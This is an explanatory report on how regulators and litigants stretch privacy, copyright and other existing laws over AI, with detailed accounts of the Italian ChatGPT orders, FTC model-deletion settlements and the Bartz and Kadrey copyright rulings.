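# Using existing law against AI risks it was not written for: privacy, copyright, product liability, antitrust and export controls

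## What does it mean to stretch a law over AI, and why is it done?

Purpose-built laws, which legislators enact to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) or a particular harm from it, are still few and patchy. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a statute on the most advanced models in 2025. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that members of the US Congress were more willing than before to regulate AI development, but that progress might be slow. Most of the law that binds AI companies is older and more general. The five bodies of law that matter most here are the law on personal data, copyright, product liability, antitrust and export controls. Officials and litigants have applied all five to AI, against both harms the drafters had in mind and risks they never considered.

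Stretching a law means applying it to a risk outside the purpose for which legislators or courts made it, either by reading its terms broadly or by using its powers in an unusual way. Much use of old law against AI involves no stretching. Charging a swindler who writes his letters with a chatbot is an ordinary use of fraud law, which exists to stop people from taking money by deceit, whatever tool they use. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also points to judges who sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court, so these sanctions didn't stretch the law either.

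Using section 606(c) of the US Communications Act of 1934 against AI would be a real stretch. The section lets the President close down certain radio-emitting devices in an emergency, and *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) noted that "devices" might include the computers and servers that run AI. A President who closed a data centre on that ground could point to some wording in the statute, though nobody has ever used the section this way. Other proposals have almost no support in the statute's wording. The US health department regulates dangerous germs and toxins, and an AI model might help someone obtain them, but Bullock and colleagues expected courts to find that a licensing scheme for AI based on that power alone exceeded the department's authority and so had no legal basis.

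The borders between these cases are disputed. *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach, 2013) describes three ways policymakers can diagnose a harm that current policy fails to address. They can call it an enforcement problem (the law is adequate, and someone should enforce it), an interpretive problem (the law would be adequate if officials read it differently) or a legislative problem (no existing law is adequate). These correspond closely to ordinary application, stretching and the absence of a legal basis. People who want a new reading tend to say they are applying the law as written, while their opponents call it a way around a legislature that lacks the votes to change the law.

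Courts sometimes accept a stretched reading of a law and sometimes reject it. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration claimed power over tobacco under its old statute, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. In 2007 the Court sided with states and environmentalists who wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to address greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) points out that the Act focused on local air pollution. Since a stretched reading may be lawful, this report uses the word "stretching" without implying blame.

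### Five laws and their triggers

Whether an old law applies to an AI company depends a good deal on how the company makes and supplies its models. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the program predicts such data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Some developers publish their weights and cannot then recall the copies. Others keep the weights and sell remote access. The customer sends a request over a network, the model runs on the company's computers, and the customer receives only the answer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

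Each of the five laws has a trigger, meaning the fact that brings conduct under it.

The main privacy law discussed below is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It is meant to protect people when others handle information about them. It applies when someone processes personal data, and "processing" covers almost anything done with information about an identifiable person, including collecting it to train AI.

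Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their works for a limited time, so that writing, composing and filming can pay. It usually comes into play when someone copies protected expression. Developers copy works to train models on them, and a model may also reproduce passages from them in its answers.

Product liability exists to compensate people injured by defective products, and to shift the cost of those injuries to the businesses that make and sell the products. A claimant must show that the item was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused an injury.

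Antitrust law protects competition. The oldest US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, was a response to industrial trusts. It applies to agreements that restrain trade and to conduct by which a firm builds or keeps a monopoly. A pact between rival AI companies to slow down for safety's sake could be an agreement that restrains trade.

Export controls keep goods and knowledge with military uses away from hostile states and other dangerous users. They apply when someone exports a controlled item, or exports to a forbidden user or for a forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. The terms "item" and "export" are both broad. Bullock and colleagues explain that software and data can be "items", and that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United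 States can count as an "export".

None of these five bodies of law applies just because a model is dangerous. A developer may infringe copyright by training a harmless model on pirated novels, but not by training a hazardous one only on licensed text. Product liability and export controls are more closely related to danger, but product liability requires an injured person and export controls require an export.

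### Five questions to ask of each law

When officials use an existing law for a new purpose, the rules and procedures designed for its original purpose come with it. Five questions help assess how well those rules and procedures suit an AI risk.

1. What triggers it? A risk that arises without the trigger is out of reach, however grave it is.
2. Whom does it bind? Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, follow the AI supply chain through seven stages, from the designers of chips to the end users. They find that measures near the chip end tend to be blunt, because companies there know little about what anyone will eventually do with the technology.
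3. Does it act before harm or after it? Prevention is worth more where harm is quick or impossible to undo, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But it requires officials to predict the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein place liability on both sides of the line, since damages come after the injury while the fear of paying them works beforehand.
4. What can a court or regulator order? This is the remedy, and it ranges from damages and fines to deletion or a ban. A company can pay a fine and leave the model running unchanged.
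5. What does the enforcer know about AI? A data protection officer, a copyright judge and an export licensing official are experts in different things. When members of Congress pressed the head of BIS in 2026 on whether the office had itself analysed the risks of certain models, he replied, according to S&P Global, that this work sat elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

### Why officials and litigants reach for old law

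The most common explanation is that legislatures are slow. Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, blamed the polarisation of Congress, which had then passed no major environmental statute in nearly 25 years. Federal agencies still had to deal with climate change and new electricity markets, and did so under statutes that fitted badly. Congress's slowness on AI does not come from a shortage of bills, since *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 alone. The explanation works less well for the American states, where lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. State officials who stretch an old law often do so alongside new ones.

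Existing powers are also available immediately. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) describe more than 80 steps that the executive branch could take without a new statute, but concede that all of them together would not be sufficient. Some powers take effect at once, such as BIS's power to impose a licence requirement on a company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without a public rule. BIS sent one to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

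Litigants have less choice than officials because they can sue only on claims the law recognises, which may not include a claim for building unsafe AI. An illustrator who fears for her profession may have a case about the copying of her pictures, and a family that blames a chatbot for a death may have one about a defective product. Their lawyers then shape the grievance to fit the claim, and the court rules on copying or defects, even if the client was mainly worried about something else.

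### Easterbrook, Lessig and the law of the horse

Lawyers had a version of this argument in the early years of the internet. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, argued that computer networks did not need their own field of law. Courts hear cases about horse sales, horse kicks, racing and veterinary care, but he thought a course on "the law of the horse" would miss the principles that connect them, which students should learn by studying contract and tort. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, also thought that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, so attempts to tailor law to the technology were futile. He advised developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to networks.

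Easterbrook did not think the law of 1996 was sound, because people could not tell what they were allowed to copy on an office photocopier, let alone online. He wanted clearer rules, new property rights in internet domain names, and standard ways to bargain over copies. His essay is a good argument for preferring general law to special law, but a weaker one for leaving general law as it stands.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that a rule's effect depends on the setting in which people apply it. For example, a ban on selling pornography to children works tolerably well in a shop, because the seller can see that the customer is a child. The same ban achieved much less on the websites of the 1990s, whose operators could not see their visitors. Lessig listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture, which online means the design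 of software and hardware. When the architecture changes, lawmakers have to decide whether to change the rule or push the designers to change the architecture.

Remote access to AI is a change of this sort. Officials built export controls around discrete transfers, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes, but a customer abroad can use a model without its weights leaving the data centre.

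Lessig also worried about regulation that hides its aim. His example was a US rule that barred doctors in government-funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. Patients would take the silence for their doctor's own judgement, and the government would avoid political blame for its policy. Stretching a law over AI carries some of the same risk, because an official who restrains a model through a law on data or trade may never have to defend a policy on AI safety in public.

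### Is existing law enough for AI?

Easterbrook's position, in its present form, rests on "generally applicable" law. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explains that this means, at a minimum, law that does not single out AI. The phrase appears in proposals for pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Cato Institute argues that such laws already cover many of the harms people fear, including fraud and discrimination, because they target the harm rather than the tool. Dickinson adds three reasons to distrust AI-specific rules: legislators cannot foresee where a technology is going, large companies will bend the rules in their own favour, and agencies find rules hard to revise.

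Support also comes from the other political side. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and critic of monopoly, complained that AI companies were seeking both their own regulator and immunity from laws against collusion.

Most of this is an argument for applying existing law in the ordinary way. The Cato Institute itself warns that agencies may interpret their rules too zealously and hold back useful AI. Dickinson trusts the common law, which judges develop case by case. That reasoning applies well to product liability but has little bearing on export controls, which an agency runs through regulations and letters.

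Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, asked the more demanding question of whether existing federal powers could add up to full oversight. They defined this as a system in which the US government could track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the creation of the models, and license their release. They answered "no". They thought a licensing programme on this scale would almost certainly need new legislation, and that in the great majority of cases a President should not create one without Congress. This does not contradict Cato, because a country can have good laws against AI-assisted fraud and still have no official who can inspect a dangerous model before its release.

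The survey then ranked the powers that might partly serve the purpose, from most to least relevant, and estimated in words how likely the government was to use each.

| Rank | Power | Likelihood of use for oversight, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act (information from industry, priority for government contracts, subsidies) | Already in use to gather information; further use reasonably likely |
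| 2 | Export controls | Already in use; further use likely |
| 3 | Emergency powers | Economic sanctions law already in use, with further use possible; section 606(c) unlikely |
| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Unlikely to serve directly; could help |
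| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| 8 | Copyright | Unlikely to serve directly; could help |
| 9 | Antitrust | Unlikely to serve directly; could help |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Unlikely |
| 11 | Controls on dangerous germs and toxins | Unlikely |

These are estimates of use only. Bullock and colleagues declined to predict how any power would fare in court, since too much would depend on the details. They also deliberately included a wide range of powers, so listing a power in the table does not mean they endorse using it. The table omits product liability and the GDPR because the survey covered powers that the US federal government could use for tracking or licensing.

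Copyright and antitrust rank low for different reasons. On copyright, Bullock and colleagues considered what would happen if OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost in court. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, and the lawsuits concerned a dataset of over 100,000 works, so the maximum would exceed $15 billion. An injunction might also temporarily halt large training runs. They expected Congress to intervene before long, which they saw as an opportunity to pass a licensing law. They treated antitrust mainly as an obstacle that officials could remove by promising not to prosecute AI companies for agreeing on safety measures.

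The Defense Production Act ranked first because of a use that depended on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Export controls, also near the top of the ranking, have been used more broadly since 2024, when the government applied them mostly to chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the Cato Institute (2026) responded by calling on Congress to act. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the department's legal authority plausible.

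## Can privacy law stop an unsafe AI system?

Italy's data protection authority used the law on personal data to make ChatGPT unavailable across the country three years before the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. The authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), is one of the national bodies that enforce the GDPR. Its case against OpenAI over ChatGPT lasted three years and led to a court defeat that left the main legal questions open.

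### From a software bug to a fine of 15 million euros

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers might also have been visible. It was a small data breach. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, put the number of Italians possibly affected at 440.

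The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry, which soon widened beyond it. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order based on preliminary findings. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the order's four grounds: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave out false information about people, and did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), the order stopped OpenAI from processing personal data through ChatGPT but did not ban ChatGPT itself. For a chatbot with user accounts, this had nearly the same effect as a ban, and OpenAI closed the service to Italian users.

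Negotiations followed quickly. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April for the ban to lift. It had to publish a notice explaining how it trained on personal data, addressed to everyone whose data it had used, not only its customers. It had to give people a way to object to that use and to correct false statements about themselves, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to add an age gate. The last two conditions, which had separate deadlines, were a plan for proper age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media whose content the Garante would approve. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and DW quoted the Garante as saying it did so "with enhanced transparency and rights for European users".

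For the campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper and took out notices in two, without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected, and its final decision, dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, listed the campaign as one of five violations. OpenAI had also reported the March data breach to the Irish regulator instead of the Italian one, could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age checks at launch. The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered a new six-month publicity campaign. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) put the fine at 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI complained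 that the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the relevant period.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision.

### What the Court of Rome decided

OpenAI had raised ten objections, including that it had broken no rule and that the fine was excessive. The court examined only the first, that the wrong country's regulator had acted.

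Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company that handles data across several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and each national regulator could act for its own residents. That changed on 15 February 2024, when the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. Italy's regulator, the Garante, had brought its formal charges three weeks earlier but did not decide the case until almost nine months later.

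The Garante had seen the problem and tried to divide the case. It sent the Irish regulator the breaches it thought were continuing, and kept those that had ended before the Irish office made Ireland's regulator the lead authority. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators coordinate. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already reached a final decision. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements. The Garante took this to exclude finished ones, but the court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge also thought it backwards to examine the nature of a breach to decide who was entitled to examine it.

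No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will now handle the charges. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), doubt that it can, because its authority over OpenAI comes from an Irish establishment that did not exist at the time of the conduct. If they are right, nobody can punish OpenAI for what it did before then. A foreign company could also launch without a European office, wait until several regulators were close to a decision, and then open an office to end every pending case.

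This gap is still a prediction, because it would arise only if the Irish regulator declined to act on the launch period or a court stopped it from acting. The judgment also has the merit of setting a clear rule about dates. However, it is a first-instance ruling by a single judge, and PPC Land (2026) noted in June that the Garante might still appeal to Italy's highest court. On its website, the Garante says only that it has "temporarily" removed the decision.

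### The GDPR rules that do safety work

The Garante's four grounds show which parts of the GDPR a regulator can use against a chatbot. Some of these rules fit the risk much better than others.

**Legal basis.** A company may process personal data only on one of six grounds. A developer that trains on web pages cannot ask everyone who appears on them for consent, and has no contract with most of them. That leaves "legitimate interest", which OpenAI chose. Chiara sets out the EDPB's test for it. The interest must be lawful, clear and present. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the interest. The company must also weigh the interest against the rights of the people in the data, and a regulator can review how it did so. The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a basis in time, but did not apply this test and left Ireland to decide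 whether legitimate interest was a good choice. PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators went further in May 2026, finding that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset.

A strict reading of the legal-basis rule could stop almost any large language model, harmless or dangerous, since nearly all of them train on text about people. The balancing step covers harm, but mainly harm that the processing does to the people in the data. People harmed in other ways, such as patients whose hospital loses power after an AI-assisted cyberattack, may not appear in the training data at all.

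The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors about them corrected. The rule suits a credit file, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry. It produces likely text, which is sometimes a false statement about a real person.

Several people have complained about false information ChatGPT gave about them. A security researcher complained to the Polish regulator about biographical details ChatGPT had invented about him. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date, only block information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man who, ChatGPT had falsely said, was convicted of murdering two of his children. The invented story included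 his real home town and the correct number of children.

OpenAI argued in Italy that no language model can be fully accurate and that it warns users of this. In 2024 a European Data Protection Board task force accepted part of that argument, agreeing that OpenAI processed the data to train a model and not necessarily to supply facts. But it also thought that users would probably take the answers as fact, and that warnings did not release the company from the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, treated the inaccuracy as a continuing problem and referred it to Ireland's regulator without ruling on it.

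The accuracy rule protects people from false statements about themselves, which can cause serious harm. It does not apply when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, because the dose is not personal data.

The Garante's concern about children came closest to ordinary product safety. It worried that they would receive answers unsuited to their age, and Clifford Chance reported that the lack of age checks was pivotal in the Garante's decision to issue the emergency order. The Garante addressed this concern indirectly, by deriving a duty to identify children from the GDPR's conditions for handling their data and its requirement that companies build data protection into their systems. Knowing users' ages does not stop a system from giving a sixteen-year-old terrible advice.

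**Automated decisions.** Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand that a human look at the case. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Of the four rules, this one was written most directly for the risk that a machine treats someone wrongly. It was not used in the ChatGPT case, since a chatbot that answers questions does not usually make decisions about the user. The article is much more useful against software that rejects job applicants.

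A fifth rule with some potential is Article 35, which requires a company to assess in advance any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". OpenAI told the Garante that the first draft of its assessment dated from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after it launched ChatGPT. A bold regulator could argue that training and running a frontier model is processing, that the people it might endanger have rights, and that the assessment must therefore cover dangerous capabilities. That would be stretching in the full sense, and it would leave a data protection office to judge whether a company's tests for biological or cyber risks were adequate.

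### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

In February 2023, before it blocked ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, an app from the US company Luka that offers users a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The regulator was worried largely about safety, because the app might affect the moods of children and emotionally fragile people, and it gave minors sexual replies. But its charges concerned the privacy notice, the legal basis for using personal data and the missing age checks. For instance, it argued that Luka could not base its use of minors' data on a contract with them.

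Garante Privacy's *AI*, a press notice of May 2025, announced a €5 million fine for these breaches and a new inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model. The regulator's technicians found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient. According to the notice, an appeal against the fine is pending.

The order against DeepSeek had a different purpose. In January 2025 the Chinese company's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days, and the Garante asked what personal data it collected and where the data went. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the two companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data. Garante Privacy (2026) put the order first in its review of 2025, when it also opened an inquiry into deepfakes. The order was still in force in March 2026, according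 to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which calls it the most visible sign that such orders matter.

DeepSeek also shows the limits of privacy law. It publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian company can download them and run them on its own computers without sending any data to China. That resolves concerns about Chinese access to Italians' conversations, but not concerns about what the model can do.

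OpenAI is not the only provider of generative AI to have been fined, so the frequent claim in accounts of the Rome judgment that its fine was the only final one is false as a general statement. Luka was fined in 2025, and in July 2026 the Garante fined the maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. *AI*, a news agency report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, mentions a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors among the failings.

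The claim seems to come from a narrower one. Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the OpenAI decision was the only final enforcement action about the period when generative AI reached the public, which it dates from November 2022 to March 2023. Even that claim needs qualifying, because the Garante judged Replika by its state on 2 February 2023, within those months. As of March 2026, however, no other European regulator had issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. "Final" here means that the regulator had finished its work, though its decision could still be appealed, as the Garante's was.

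### Orders to delete a model

A model deletion order is an order to destroy a model because the developer obtained or used the training data unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has issued several.

The clearest case is Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that recognised faces and grouped pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users from July 2018 that it would not use face recognition on their pictures unless they switched it on. For most users this was untrue until April 2019, because the feature was on by default and they had no way to turn it off. Meanwhile, the company took millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public collections and used them to develop face recognition technology,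 some of which it sold to business customers. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

Everalbum settled in January 2021 without paying a fine, but agreed to delete the photos it should not have kept, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed using its users' pictures. Deleting the models makes the remedy strong, because a company that took data unlawfully and had to delete only the data would keep the more valuable model it had trained. For a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, losing the model would hurt far more than most fines.

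The FTC's complaint was about broken promises, and did not address whether the technology was accurate or whether a stalker could use it. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model in September 2020, trained without Ever users' pictures. The order required the company to destroy one model, but the capability stayed on the market. That result makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from profiting from other people's photos, but it does not keep a dangerous tool out of circulation.

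The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, came closer to addressing safety because it concerned a system's effects on people. The agency alleged that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff had followed them around or accused them in front of others. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and could not use such systems for surveillance for five years. But the FTC acted after the injuries had occurred, and against a retailer that had used the technology carelessly.

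European regulators may have the same power. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, says a regulator could order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, where that is proportionate. None of the Italian orders against OpenAI required either.

### A dangerous model without personal data

Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on the genetic sequences of viruses and bacteria, plus chemistry textbooks with the authors' names removed. Nothing in the training data is about an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to the training. The model might still help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. If the laboratory sold access, the GDPR would cover its customers' accounts and the personal details in their requests, but not the answers about pathogens.

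One might object that the example is artificial, because today's leading chatbots all train on enormous amounts of web text. OpenAI told the Garante that 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Such text is full of personal data, so in practice a regulator will nearly always be able to invoke privacy law.

The regulator can ask only for what data protection law covers. The nine conditions it set in April 2023 dealt with notices, objections, corrections, the legal basis, age checks and publicity. None dealt with whether the model could write malware or help a poisoner. OpenAI responded with web pages, forms and an age gate, which it could add without retraining the model. If the model had been dangerous in March, it would have been just as dangerous when it returned in April.

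### What the Italian orders changed

Defenders of privacy law can fairly reply that its regulators were the first who could order a chatbot offline at all, since the EU had not yet passed the AI Act in the spring of 2023. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, issued its order ten days after the breach. Within another month, OpenAI had changed a product with 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy alone. It had published an explanation of how it trained its models, made its privacy policy visible before sign-up, and given users a form to keep their conversations out of training. It also made the form for objection and deletion available across Europe. Cross-Border Data Forum thinks OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily.

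The age checks were weaker than some accounts suggest, because they relied on users' honesty. New users had to enter a date of birth, and existing users had to confirm that they were over 13. OpenAI did not tell the Garante until September 2023 that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to check ages from identity documents or to estimate them from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. The Garante did not rule on whether this was good enough.

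Ireland's regulator has obtained changes earlier, before or during training. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, easier objections and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court over the use of posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using them permanently. Both companies went on developing their models. As with Everalbum, the law controlled the training data but put few limits on the models' output.

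The Rome judgment leaves in place the power that worked fastest, which is to impose provisional measures. The Tribunale di Roma noted that the GDPR still lets any national regulator do this when people's rights need urgent protection, even where another country's regulator has the lead. The measures can last at most three months. That is long enough to force a company to negotiate, as it was with OpenAI, but a regulator who thought a model too dangerous to return would need another law to keep it offline.

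## What can copyright law reach besides the ownership of works?

On paper, a US court hearing a copyright case can do more to an AI company than the Italian regulator could. It can award damages for every work the company copied, permanently forbid further copying, and order the company to destroy the infringing copies. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporated its articles. If a court granted that request, it would take frontier models off the market without the newspaper having to show that they were dangerous.

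### How a claim over training works

The claimant must own a copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression. Copying is easy to show for a language model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described four kinds of copy that Anthropic made of each book it chose for training. The first was a working copy, the second was a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, and the third was a copy with the text converted into numbers, which was copied repeatedly during training. The fourth was a compressed copy that the plaintiffs argued was in the finished model, and the judge assumed they were right. Anthropic admitted that it could not estimate the total number of copies.

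Copyright covers the wording of a work but not the facts or ideas in it. The publisher of a chemistry textbook can object when a developer copies its pages, but not when a model explains a reaction from the book in different words. Copyright also does not cover a person's face or voice, though some lawmakers want a similar right over both.

In the United States, the developer's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. The developer has to prove it, and the judge weighs four factors:

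1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
2. the nature of the original work
3. how much of the work the developer took
4. the effect on the market for the work.

None of the four concerns the safety of the resulting product.

If the defence fails, an owner who registered the work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court can also issue an injunction and order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment for making them. An order to destroy a model would probably depend on persuading the court that the model itself is an infringing copy.

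### How Anthropic got its books

*Bartz*, which three authors brought against Anthropic in 2024, shows what copyright law responds to. Anthropic's founders wanted a permanent library of "all the books in the world". In 2021 one of them downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, and at least five million more files from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). The company took another two million from another pirate site in 2022. According to the court, Anthropic could have bought books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 it instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

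Judge William Alsup ruled on each practice separately in June 2025. He held that training on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one, but keeping a library of pirated books was not. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a passage in which he called such piracy "irredeemably infringing" even if a company trained on the files at once and then discarded them. He said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept the files.

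Anthropic had bought all the books at issue and had also pirated at least two by each author, so it could hold the same text lawfully in one file and unlawfully in another. Its liability depended on how it obtained the files. Alsup's reasoning would have led to the same result even if Claude had been able to guide a user through making a nerve agent. Under that reasoning, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought every book from the start.

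The models' behaviour mattered only in whether they gave users infringing copies. Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word. But Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given users such a copy. Copyright therefore gives developers a reason to control what their models produce, but only to prevent the output of protected text.

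Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over the pirated library, which was due in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The number of books is far below seven million because the settlement left out duplicates and books without timely US registration. The administrator expected to send the first payments by 15 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained.

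These sums are much smaller than the theoretical $15 billion that Bullock and colleagues mentioned for OpenAI in 2024, and the statutory maximum in *Bartz* itself was even higher.

| Calculation | Works | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, maximum discussed in 2024 | 100,000 | $150,000 | $15 billion |
| *Bartz*, statutory maximum | 482,000 | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |
| *Bartz*, actual settlement | 482,000 | about $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
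| *Bartz*, statutory minimum | 482,000 | $750 | $361.5 million |

Anthropic paid about 2% of the maximum and roughly four times the minimum. In total, it paid a tenth of the 2024 figure, for nearly five times as many works.

### Four other cases

Two days after Alsup's order, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models, partly on books from LibGen. Chhabria found the training highly transformative and the authors' evidence of market harm too weak. He also suggested that other authors might win by arguing "market dilution", the theory that a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of them copies the originals. Law professor Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, stresses that this was a side remark, made without argument from the parties, and rejects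 the theory because copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. If courts adopted it, a model's abilities would matter more in copyright cases, but the relevant ability would be writing things that sell. The ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by contrast, the courts ruled against the AI developer. Ross, a start-up, built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the tool on material that drew on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's legal database, Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, so Ross obtained the content through another company. In February 2025, a trial judge ruled against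 Ross on 2,243 headnotes. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

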